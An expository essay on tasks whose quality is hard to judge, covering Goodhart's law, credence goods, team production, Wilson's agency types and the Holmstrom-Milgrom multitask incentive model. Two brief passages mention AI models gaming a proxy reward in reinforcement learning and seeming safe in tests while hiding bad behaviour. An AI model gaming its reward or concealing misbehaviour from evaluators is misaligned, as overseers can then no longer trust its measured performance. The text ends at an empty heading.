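# Easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge tasks, and how to reward quality that is difficult to measure

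## Tasks, judges and rewards

Anyone who pays for work, funds it or trains others to do it has to decide whether the work was good. Some tasks can be judged in seconds without dispute, but with others the judgment takes years, competent people disagree, or nobody ever finds out. Pay, promotion, grants and prizes depend on these judgments, and so does the training of AI systems, because developers score what the systems produce and use the scores to train them. Economists, sociologists of science and AI researchers have each studied what happens when a reward depends on a quality that the person giving it cannot observe well.

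A single job can include both kinds of task. A researcher who writes software may spend her morning fixing code that fails a test, which is a small program that runs another program and compares its output with the expected result. After each change she can rerun the test and see within seconds whether the code passes, and a colleague who knows nothing about the project could read the result. In the afternoon she has to choose the question her group will work on next year. She can't run a test to find out whether she has chosen well, and her colleagues disagree. If the project succeeds, some of the success will be luck, and nobody will see what the rejected questions would have yielded.

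The two tasks have the same structure. A *performer* (a person, a team or an AI system) does the work. A *judge* (a manager, a prize committee, a customer or a computer program) assesses it and so decides the *reward*. Since the judge can seldom observe quality directly, the assessment relies on a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the quality the judge wants. The test result is a fairly close proxy for working software. The usual proxies for a good choice of research question are the resulting papers, citations and grants, which all arrive late and depend on much besides the choice.

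An *easy-to-judge task* is one on which the available judges can tell good work from bad quickly, reliably and with little effort. On a *hard-to-judge task*, the available judges disagree, err systematically, or find out which work was good too late to reward it. The same task can therefore be easy or hard to judge, depending on who is available. A structural engineer can spot a bad bridge design that a town council would approve, so the task is easy to judge with the engineer on the panel and hard without her. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes experiments on tasks that are easy for experts to judge and hard for non-experts. Experts would supply the right answer, and researchers would then test how far various aids help non-experts reach it.

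Judges can sometimes get a better proxy by waiting longer or accepting more risk. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives the example of a new drug. Giving it to patients yields the most direct evidence but may kill one of them. A petri dish test harms nobody, but it may not predict what the drug does in the body. In a milder case from office work, nobody can tell right away whether a statement of company culture is good, but an owner willing to wait might eventually look for its effect on profits.

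### Three kinds of difficulty

When people call a task hard, they may mean that it is hard to do, hard to specify or hard to judge. A task is hard to do when few performers succeed at it. It is hard to specify when nobody can write down in advance what would count as success. It is hard to judge when the available judges cannot tell whether the finished work succeeded.

A new theorem is hard to prove, but a proof is fairly easy to judge, because mathematicians agree on what a proof is and a specialist can often follow in days or weeks an argument that took its author years. False proofs can still be convincing, and Bowkis and colleagues count such proofs among the errors that current AI models already make.

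No one can state a rule that separates all pictures of buses from all other pictures, because the colours, angles and half-hidden wheels vary too much. Yet a child can recognise a bus in a photograph, and another child can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who use this example, place writing in the same category, as a task that is hard to define but still open to reliable human feedback. That seems right for a clear email but doubtful for a novel.

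Assessing a research programme is hard on all three counts. The people who direct it have to judge whether each line of research deserves its funding and whether the programme as a whole is broad enough. The same paper lists this among the tasks where human judgement goes wrong.

This confusion can lead managers to the wrong fix. A manager who thinks the problem is in the specification will write longer instructions. If the problem is that the work is hard to judge, longer instructions give the performer more requirements to meet but don't help the manager tell good work from bad.

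### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI researchers distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task* has clear criteria of success. Judges can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. These definitions come from Bowkis and colleagues, who treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They credit the distinction to Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and wrote the post *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* in November 2024.

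In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk from July 2024, Leike (2024) was already describing fuzzy tasks as ones that "might not have one crisp, correct answer". His examples were judging which of two replies from an AI assistant is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a person came to harm somewhere in a long record of an AI system's actions. He also said that the true answer exists but that the judge can usually only approximate it. His list mixes questions that are hard to specify because they have no single right answer with questions that are hard to judge because nobody can look up the right answer. He thought most such questions in 2024 were still easy enough that a developer could simply pay people to answer them, but he did not expect that to last.

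*Benchmarking real work*, an essay on testing AI systems with tasks from engineers' own jobs, defines fuzziness differently, as how hard a task is to evaluate. A task can be hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear, or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. Neither is true of the bus, so it is not fuzzy by this definition.

The tasks that are troublesome to reward are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". The word "systematically" is important because adding judges does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each judge's score equals the true quality plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The mean score of n judges then has an error variance of σ²/n, so using a hundred judges cuts the typical error to a tenth. If the judges also share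 a bias b, their mean score approaches the true quality plus b as n grows.

The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists accepted it so widely that polling more of them would not have revealed the error. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues write that supporting evidence was lacking, which is slightly unfair, since the other waves physicists knew did travel in a medium.

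Many tasks that look easy to judge have parts that are hard to judge. In the example of the researcher's morning, it is easy to see that the failing test now passes, but harder to tell whether her repair is good. A commenter on *Benchmarking real work*, writing from the point of view of the engineers who keep software services running, wants to know whether a change will minimise later maintenance and whether it will break and wake someone at two in the morning. The test doesn't measure either. The essay treats human opinion as the standard here, for example whether a project's maintainers say they would accept the change.

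### Checking and producing

Judging work usually takes far less effort than doing it, which makes it practical to reward work by its quality. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, proposed as a general principle that evaluating is easier than generating. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in. Otherwise, he argued, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know who was good. Buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build, although they can judge the battery only later. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, adds sudoku and crossword puzzles as examples.

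Computer science has an exact version of this idea. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Formally, there is a checking procedure V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when V(x, w) accepts for some certificate w, and both the length of w and the running time of V are at most polynomial in the length of x. If the problem is whether a sudoku of some size has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking one, but there is no accepted proof.

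This definition guarantees a certificate only for "yes". Nobody knows a comparably short way to show, in every case, that a sudoku has no solution. Code review has the same asymmetry. Leike pointed out that he can confirm a bug much more easily than he could have found it if someone shows him the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. He also conceded that the bugs someone points out may not be all the bugs. Confirming that none remain can take more work than writing the program did.

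Some work is harder to check than to produce. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese-language commentary on Wei's post, gives the examples of an essay whose facts take longer to verify than the essay took to write, and a scientific hypothesis that is easy to propose but may take years to test. An adversary makes checking harder still, because the checker has to handle whatever arrives, while the writer can pick one convenient case. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. A sensible checker therefore requires the writer to supply a proof that the program stops, and rejects any program that comes without one.

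Leike gave two exceptions of his own: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. A member of his audience replied that digital signatures are the opposite, since they are very hard to forge without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Leike was also unsure whether the principle holds for economic policy, because he doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good. He still thought it holds for academic research.

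Preparation can make a task easier to judge. A competition math problem becomes easy to mark once someone has written the answer key, and code becomes easier to check once someone has written thorough tests. NOTA6 also lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, a judge can check many candidates at once, the result tracks real quality with little noise, and the scores let the judge rank the candidates. Choosing next year's research question meets hardly any of these conditions.

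When a person has to do the grading, *Benchmarking real work* aims for it to take about 5 per cent of the time the task itself takes. This is a rough target that nobody has measured. The essay expects graders to be faster than this when they have just done the same task themselves.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy that tracks quality well today may stop doing so once a reward depends on it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When Goodhart was at the Bank of England, central banks were trying to steer their economies by setting targets for the money supply, based on past relationships between money and the rest of the economy. He discussed this practice in "Problems of Monetary Management", written for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, and remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts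 pressure on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's Law* (2018), describes the line as a humorous throwaway. The observation behind it was that the breakdowns in economic relationships in 1973 and 1974 seemed most extreme for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets, although the oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust would have weakened many relationships anyway. He repeats a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a few countries in turbulent years, but the pattern has since proved much more general.

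The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended Goodhart's law to all measures, saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as overuse, in which people use a metric to improve a system but push it so far that further optimisation is useless or harmful. More cautiously, a proxy tends to become less reliable once rewards depend on it.

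Rewarding a score can make it a worse measure of quality by increasing the variation that has nothing to do with quality. Let a performer's score be S = Q + E, where Q is real quality and E is everything else that affects the score, and let the two vary independently. The share of the variation in scores that reflects quality is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)), which is one half if the two variances are equal. Now suppose S is rewarded, and some performers raise E by padding, coaching or picking easy cases while others don't. If the variance of E triples and that of Q stays the same, the share falls to a quarter, even though average scores may be higher than before. If everyone raised E by the same amount, the ranking would not change, and only the general level of scores would mislead. The damage therefore depends on how easily performers can raise the score without doing better work, and on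 how unevenly they do so. A score that is hard to raise without doing the job well can be rewarded quite heavily.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to train AI systems, also needs a judge. The system meets a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters so that actions which led to high rewards become more probable. The goal is to maximise the expected total, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The judge is whatever computes those rewards. Leike remarked that judging chess is really easy, because the judge only has to look at who won and doesn't need to understand the strategy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), asked how anyone would give an equally objective reward for summarising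 an article, telling a joke or answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software. Developers often fall back on a prediction of what people will like, which Karpathy called a proxy objective, and he warned that a model soon learns to game it. A human researcher with a badly designed bonus may still do careful work out of curiosity or pride, but the algorithm adjusts an AI system using only the reward.

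## Why important work is often hard to judge

Good chess is easy to reward because a game ends within hours, each player makes all of their own moves, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. Few jobs that matter to other people have all three properties. A judge can sometimes make up for a missing property by waiting or hiring an expert, but in some cases nothing can make up for it.

### Late results, luck and missing comparisons

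Some of a school's most important results appear only after its students leave. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993) imagines a very good inner-city high school that sends few students to Princeton but many to jobs at Lockheed or the Bank of America. The students may find work a year or two after graduating, and no routine reporting system records those jobs. University admissions happen sooner and are recorded, so anyone who judges the school by them will underrate it. A private school could in principle wait to see whether the market keeps it open, but Wilson notes that most heads are unwilling to wait that long and look for earlier signs.

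Prompt results can mislead too, because the people being judged control only part of what happens. The share of a hospital's patients who recover from a disease may depend more on how they look after themselves than on the hospital. Chance would affect results even if all patients were identical. Suppose one surgeon loses 2 per cent of her patients in a certain operation and a less skilled colleague loses 4 per cent. If each operates on 100 people, the less skilled surgeon will have no more deaths than the better one about 27 per cent of the time. After 1,000 operations each, that probability is below 1 per cent. But a minister may reform the pension system only once, and a researcher chooses perhaps ten major questions in a career, which is too few for luck to average out.

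Prevention is also hard to judge because, when it succeeds, little happens. In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers feared widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and little went wrong. Defenders credit the repairs, while sceptics point out that some countries that did much less also had few problems. The benefit of a precaution is the difference between the damage without it and the damage with it, but once someone has taken the precaution, nobody can observe the damage without it. If little damage occurs, the precaution may have averted a disaster, or there may never have been one coming.

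Police work is hard to judge by crime figures. Wilson argues that the police are not necessarily to blame when murders or robberies rise, or responsible when they fall. Departments therefore rely on response times, arrest rates and the share of cases they clear, which may have no relationship to crime or public order.

### Credence goods

A judge may have the finished work in front of her and still lack the knowledge to assess it. Economists study this problem in buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out the usual classification of goods in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers already know the qualities of an ordinary good, such as petrol. They have to inspect a search good, such as clothes, before buying it, and they learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. They may not know the quality of a *credence good*, such as a car repair or an operation, even after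 using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that a customer can usually tell afterwards whether a service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. If a car runs after a repair, the owner learns that the mechanic did at least as much work as it needed. She doesn't learn how much it needed, so a new engine looks the same to her whether the old one was beyond repair or needed a small adjustment.

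*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as they would if the old ones had been faulty. Similarly, a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels fine. The reverse mistake is also possible. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist neglected it.

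Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can exploit this ignorance: undertreatment (too little work to solve the problem), overtreatment (more work than the problem needs) and overcharging (a bill for work the expert did not do). They begin with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The old part shows that he replaced something, which rules out one kind of overcharging, but it reveals overtreatment only to a customer who can tell a worn part from a good one.

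Some evidence suggests that experts act differently depending on what their customers know. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of doctors and their families. This is suggestive, but doctors' families may also be healthier, or may refuse operations that would have helped them. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment with taxis in Athens that gives more direct evidence, because the researchers varied what passengers appeared to know. Drivers took passengers who seemed less informed on significantly longer detours.

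Competition doesn't always solve the problem. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers choose prices that make honesty profitable if customers are alike, it is much cheaper for one expert to do both diagnosis and repair, and customers either can verify which treatment they received or are legally protected against an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni's model has no equilibrium without fraud, and the amount of fraud depends on how long the suppliers' queues are. The results are compatible because Chiu and Karni's customers differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion.

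Better judges help, but their judgment may come too late to affect the decision. A pathologist can examine an appendix only after a surgeon has removed it. In a multi-hospital study by Strong, Blencowe and Bhangu, surgeons judged 2,642 appendices during operations to be inflamed, and pathologists later found that 254 of them (9.6 per cent) were normal. Senior surgeons did no better than junior ones. Misdiagnosis can be much more common in some groups of patients. In *New imaging has not reduced unneeded surgery for appendicitis*, Neary (2001) reported that nearly a quarter of appendectomies in women of childbearing age removed an uninfected appendix.

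These figures can't be used directly to score surgeons. An inflamed appendix can burst, so operating on a doubtful case may be the right decision even when the appendix turns out to be healthy. A surgeon who never removes a healthy appendix may be waiting too long to operate.

### Team production

When several people produce something together, a judge may see what they produced and still be unable to tell who deserves the reward. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz based a theory of the firm on this problem in "Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization" (1972). Their example is two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Someone who knows only the total weight loaded in a day cannot tell how much each man contributed.

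Alchian and Demsetz define *team production* as work in which one person's input changes how much another's adds to output. If output is Z and the inputs are X₁ and X₂, then ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero. Two clerks who stamp separate piles of forms are not a team in this sense, since a manager can count each pile. For teams, Alchian and Demsetz thought that someone has to watch how people work and pay them for their effort. They would let this monitor keep whatever is left after everyone else is paid, which gives him a reason to watch carefully.

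*Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* distinguishes contributions that are hard to measure from contributions that nobody can separate even in principle. Suppose two porters load 40 crates together, each crate too heavy for one person. If either porter stays home, no crates get loaded, so each porter's marginal contribution is 40 crates. These contributions add up to 80, twice the number actually loaded. A camera could show that one porter was slacking, but it couldn't show how many of the 40 crates to credit to each. Much research is like this, for example when one person has the idea for an experiment and another is the only one who can build the apparatus.

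### Several qualities and disputed criteria

Work usually has several qualities, and even a judge who can measure each one has to weigh them against each other. If one police officer scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 5 for courtesy, and another scores 6 and 9, the second is better by 7.5 to 7 when the qualities count equally, but the first is better by 8 to 6.75 when speed counts three times as much. A chief who rewards only speed because it is easier to record gives officers a reason to neglect courtesy.

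Sometimes people disagree about whether a result is good. Wilson proposes that the police should aim for safe, orderly neighbourhoods, relying on Wesley Skogan's finding that demographic groups broadly agree about what such a neighbourhood is. He suggests hiring a resident to regularly count panhandlers, suspected drug dealers and sleeping vagrants on the street. This is a sensible way to get a number, but a resident who believes that a homeless man has every right to sleep on a public bench will not accept his removal as an improvement, however accurate or detailed the count.

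### Wilson's four types of agency

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe employees' daily work and whether they can observe its results.

| | Managers can observe results | Managers cannot readily observe results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as a workplace safety inspectorate or an army in peacetime |
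| **Managers cannot readily observe the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school or a police patrol force |

A tax office can count both the returns its staff examine and the money they collect. An army in peacetime can watch soldiers drill, but it can't find out whether the drill would win a war. During a war, a commander may not be able to see what his units are doing, but he soon learns which side holds the town. Of the four, the head teacher has the hardest time judging the work, because she is rarely in the classroom and much of what the children learn shows up later or has other causes.

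*Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (2020) measured how observable agencies' results are by coding more than 20,000 objectives that US federal agencies had stated in their performance reports between 2000 and 2012. It counted an objective as observable if the agency's own activities directly account for whether it is met, and as unobservable if success depends on other people or on social and economic conditions. By this definition, which is narrower than the everyday one, a city's crime rate is an unobservable result of policing even though anyone can look it up.

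An agency can move from one cell of the table to another. Wilson thought the search for better measures of police performance would fail as long as it used figures for whole cities or precincts. He recommended picking a specific problem in a small area, such as a bar with frequent brawls, and comparing conditions before and after the police act. Fewer other causes can affect the result in a small area. He partly accepted the objection that crime may move to the next street instead of stopping, but he believed the displacement was usually much less than complete.

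### Delayed answers and missing answers

A strategy memo is hard to judge on the day its author hands it in. Six months later, some of its predictions have come true or failed, and a reader can check whether the reasoning held up. Forecasts also become easier to judge with time, but a single outcome is weak evidence. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been right about the odds. If she has made 100 such forecasts and only 40 of the events happened, she was overconfident.

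Some delayed answers arrive only because someone investigates. The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for a general audience, notes that more than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used performance-enhancing drugs throughout his career. It was too late to rerun the races, though officials could still take away his titles.

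The value of other work is never settled. Ten years after a research programme ends, researchers may still disagree about whether it was worth pursuing, because nobody pursued the alternatives. Waiting solves the problem of late results, and it reduces the effect of luck when the performer repeats the task many times. But it can't show what would have happened without a precaution or how much each porter contributed to moving the crates, and it can't make people agree on what they want.

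Waiting for results can even make work harder to judge. A test at the end of the school year misses much of what a teacher achieved. Her pupils' careers at forty reflect more of it, but by then universities, employers, marriages and recessions have affected them too. Later results tend to be closer to what the judge cares about but harder to attribute to whoever is being judged. Long-term funding gives results time to appear, but the funder still has to work out who was responsible for them.

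### Are important tasks harder to judge?

Unimportant tasks can have these difficulties too. One argument that important tasks have them more often is that important work often affects many people or the distant future. Effects on the distant future can't be seen until long after the work is done. Effects on a whole country are mixed with everything else that happens there, usually involve many contributors, and touch people who want different things. Comparisons are also harder to find, because a central bank has only one national economy and can't test a policy on half of it the way a clerk can try a new form on half of her customers.

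Large effects can also make work easier to judge. A simple trial needs only about a quarter as many participants to detect an effect twice as large with the same statistical power. In the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, for example, doctors randomly gave about 400,000 American schoolchildren either the vaccine or a placebo, and the vaccinated children caught polio less than half as often. The vaccine was important partly because any child could catch polio, which also made it possible to find hundreds of thousands of children for the trial.

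Society also spends more on judging things when failure would be terrible. Engineers can drive loaded lorries onto a new bridge before it opens, and inspect it for decades afterwards. It is harder to judge whether the town needed a bridge there. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives the example of cars, which manufacturers crash test and drivers try out away from heavy traffic. The faults that get through typically lead to a handful of accidents and a recall. Researchers test drugs in vitro, then in animals, then in people, and the essay describes each stage as a reasonable guide to the next. This overstates how much the early stages predict, as most drugs that enter human trials still fail, but the human trials themselves are a good test. The essay places AI safety at the other extreme, because a system that behaves well in a test may only have become better at hiding bad behaviour.

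Plenty of trivial work is also hard to judge. Nobody will ever know whether a different seating plan would have made a wedding dinner livelier. All the guests shaped the evening, they disagree about what makes a good dinner, and the couple won't repeat it. People seldom notice such cases because so little depends on them, which makes the link between how important work is and how hard it is to judge look stronger than it is.

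There is a better argument for the weaker claim that the important work still undone tends to be hard to judge. Suppose a society has 100 important tasks that are easy to judge and 100 equally important ones that are hard to judge. Performers prefer the easy-to-judge tasks because they can show that they succeeded and collect the reward. They finish 90 of these and 30 of the hard-to-judge ones. That leaves 10 easy-to-judge tasks and 70 hard-to-judge ones, so 87.5 per cent of the remaining important work is hard to judge, even though importance and difficulty of judging were unrelated at the start.

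More generally, if the two groups are equally large and performers finish a share e of the easy-to-judge tasks and a share h of the hard-to-judge ones, the hard-to-judge share of what remains is (1 − h) / [(1 − h) + (1 − e)]. This depends on the ratio of the two unfinished shares, 1 − h and 1 − e, which is 7 to 1 in the example. If performers instead finished 60 easy-to-judge tasks and 50 hard-to-judge ones, only 56 per cent of the remaining tasks would be hard to judge. In the original example, however, 90 of the 120 completed tasks (75 per cent) are easy to judge, so someone who studied only past successes would conclude that important work is usually easy to judge.

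The real gap may be smaller than in the example. Some valuable tasks remain undone because they are hard to do, although judging them would be fairly easy. Trials could show whether a drug reversed Alzheimer's disease, and the inventor of one that did would receive a large reward. Other easy-to-judge tasks recur, since bridges need new inspections and every generation of children needs vaccines. The example also assumes that somebody knows which 30 hard-to-judge tasks performers have finished, but in practice that is part of what people dispute.

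The case for a general link between importance and difficulty of judging therefore rests on argument, and the selection argument doesn't depend on one. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* measures whether results are observable but not how important the objectives are. A direct test would need a broad sample of tasks, with one group rating their importance and another measuring how well judges can assess them. The importance ratings would be the weak point, because how much a task matters is often hard to judge for the same reasons as how well it was done.

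## How rewarding one measure shifts effort

When a job includes both easy-to-judge and hard-to-judge tasks, an employer who wants to pay for results can often pay only for the easy-to-judge ones. The best-known essay on the consequences is by the management scholar Steven Kerr, who published it in 1975 and updated it in 1995. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) starts from the observation that people and animals find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded".

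Kerr compared American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War they could expect to go home once they had won, whereas in Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, however the war was going. Kerr argued that the Vietnam rule rewarded soldiers for staying out of danger until their tour ended. In another of his examples, college basketball coaches praise teamwork, but a player who passes instead of shooting scores less and is less likely to get a professional contract. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who tries to hit them even when the situation calls for something else.

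These are anecdotes, and the two wars differed in much besides the rules for going home. Kerr thought some reward systems go wrong because managers like simple criteria they can count and tend to overlook behaviour that is hard to see, but that others produce exactly what their designers privately want. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that accounting researchers who later used the essay reduced Kerr's "reward system" to bonus plans, as though measuring a behaviour and paying for it were enough to get it.

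An employer who accepts Kerr's point still needs a model to determine how much unmeasured work a bonus will displace and whether the loss is bigger than the gain.

### A model with several tasks

In the standard model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a performer chooses the amounts of effort t₁, t₂, …, tₙ to put into n tasks. These efforts cost him C(t), expressed in money, and bring the employer an expected benefit B(t).

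The employer can't see the efforts. In the simplest version she sees a signal xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ for each task, where εᵢ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σᵢ². If nobody can measure a task, its σᵢ² is infinite. She pays a wage of β + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, where β is a fixed sum and each aᵢ is the bonus per unit of measured performance.

The errors make the wage uncertain, and r measures how much the performer dislikes that. The model's assumptions imply that an uncertain wage is worth its mean minus r/2 times its variance to him. If the errors are independent, his net gain is

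β + Σaᵢtᵢ − C(t) − (r/2)Σaᵢ²σᵢ².

He chooses the efforts that maximise this, so on every task he works on, he adds effort until its marginal cost, Cᵢ, equals the bonus aᵢ. The employer anticipates his choice and sets the bonuses to maximise their joint surplus, B(t) − C(t) − (r/2)Σaᵢ²σᵢ². The fixed sum β drops out because it only moves money between them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a performer enjoys work up to a point, whereas economists had usually assumed that people won't work without incentive pay. C can therefore fall before it rises as effort increases. A teacher on a fixed salary will then teach some of everything, and if her employer rewards only part of it, she may do less of the rest.

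Suppose that a test measures how well she teaches basic skills (t₁), while nobody can measure how well she teaches higher-order thinking (t₂). If the best arrangement includes some of both, the best bonus on the test score is

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The subscripts on B and C denote derivatives. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task's marginal cost rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is how fast the marginal cost of one task changes as the teacher does more of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same time and energy, and negative when doing one makes the other easier.

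The numerator is the gain from one more unit of work on basic skills (t₁) minus the loss from the work on thinking skills (t₂) that it displaces. Since thinking skills earn no bonus, the teacher works on them until a little more would stop being pleasant, which is where C₂ = 0. One more unit of t₁ raises C₂ by C₁₂, so she has to cut t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring C₂ back to zero. Each extra unit of t₁ therefore gains B₁ and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂.

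The denominator accounts for risk. The best bonus is smaller when the test is noisier, when the teacher is more cautious, or when she responds less to money, because the expression in brackets is the inverse of her response, dt₁/da₁. The denominator is never less than 1, so noise can shrink the bonus but can't change its sign. The numerator therefore determines whether the employer should pay any bonus.

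If risk mattered as much as the formula implies, incentive pay should be lower in more uncertain lines of work. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), Prendergast found little support for that prediction in research on executives, sharecroppers and franchises. He argues that employers in uncertain settings often don't know what the performer ought to be doing, so they leave the decisions to him and pay for results. The finding is evidence against the formula's denominator but not against the argument about competing tasks.

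Prendergast reports that economists called this argument "multi-tasking". The *multitask problem* is that employees put less effort into unmeasured duties when an employer rewards the measured ones.

### A worked example

Let the cost of effort be ½(t₁² + t₂²) + c·t₁t₂, where c is the degree to which the tasks compete. The performer also gets satisfaction worth 6 from each unit of either effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation, C is the cost of effort minus this satisfaction, which leaves C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = c. The employer pays a bonus a₁ on t₁ only. The performer's best choice satisfies two equations:

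t₁ + c·t₂ = 6 + a₁

t₂ + c·t₁ = 6

Suppose that a unit of t₁ is worth 1 to the employer, a unit of t₂ is worth 3, and c = 0.5.

| Bonus on t₁ | Measured effort t₁ | Unmeasured effort t₂ | Value before pay | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 32 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

An employer who looks only at measured output will see it triple, but the value of the work falls by a quarter and she also pays a bonus of 72. The joint surplus (the value of the work plus the performer's satisfaction, minus his cost of effort) falls much faster, because he works harder at the less useful task and no longer enjoys the extra work.

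If the performer doesn't mind risk, r = 0 and the formula gives a best bonus of 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. So the employer should fine him slightly for measured work, to move some of his effort to the task that is worth more. This is rarely practical, because a salesman who loses money on each recorded sale, for example, will stop recording sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when a performer can freely lower his score, the best feasible bonus is zero, even if the measure is perfectly reliable.

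With c = 0.2 the tasks compete less, and the formula gives a best bonus of 1 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.4. This bonus raises the joint surplus only from 50 to about 50.1. A bonus of 3 would raise the value of the work from 20 to 21.25 but cut the joint surplus to about 46.6, because the extra effort costs the performer more than it brings in. Noise would lower the best bonus, from 0.4 to about 0.2 if rσ₁² = 1.

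### When a bonus does little harm

A bonus on the measured task is worthwhile if B₁ is greater than B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. In the example, c must therefore be below one third.

If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus on one increases effort on both. A programmer who gets a bonus for fixing bugs may learn the code better and so find it easier to improve its design. With c = −0.5, a bonus of 3 moves the efforts from (12, 12) to (16, 14), and the best bonus is 2.5. But work on one task has to make the other easier for the person doing both. Pupils may need basic skills before they can reason well, but that alone won't stop a teacher from neglecting reasoning, because the cross-derivative of B does not appear in the formula. She will neglect it less if teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier for her to teach.

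Other tasks hardly compete for a worker's effort. A receptionist who answers the phone faster all morning may have just as much time to order supplies on a quiet afternoon. When C₁₂ is zero, the formula simplifies to B₁/(1 + rσ₁²C₁₁), and the employer can set the bonus without considering the other task.

Sometimes the measured task produces most of the value. If c stays at 0.5 but a unit of t₁ is worth 3 and a unit of t₂ is worth 1, the efforts in the table stay the same, but the value of the work now rises from 16 to 26 to 36. The joint surplus rises from 40 to 44 and then falls to 36, so a moderate bonus is better than either no bonus or a large one. A parcel courier is probably in this position, because his customers would like him to be friendly but mainly want the parcel.

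The argument also depends on performers putting some effort into the unmeasured task without a bonus. A performer who gets no satisfaction from either task does nothing for a fixed wage. If satisfaction is set to zero in the original example, a bonus of 1 raises t₁ from zero to one unit, and t₂ stays at zero. Much of the dispute over paying teachers for test scores is therefore about motives. Critics assume that teachers already encourage curiosity and creative thinking without extra pay, and someone who doubts that has less reason to worry about the bonus.

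The model describes pay over a month, a quarter or a year for work where results build up through steady effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider it best suited to piece rates and commissions, but admit that they apply it more widely because it is so easy to work with. It fits the researcher's choice of next year's question less well, because that choice doesn't produce measured output that builds up steadily and that a bonus could reward.

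### The case for a fixed wage

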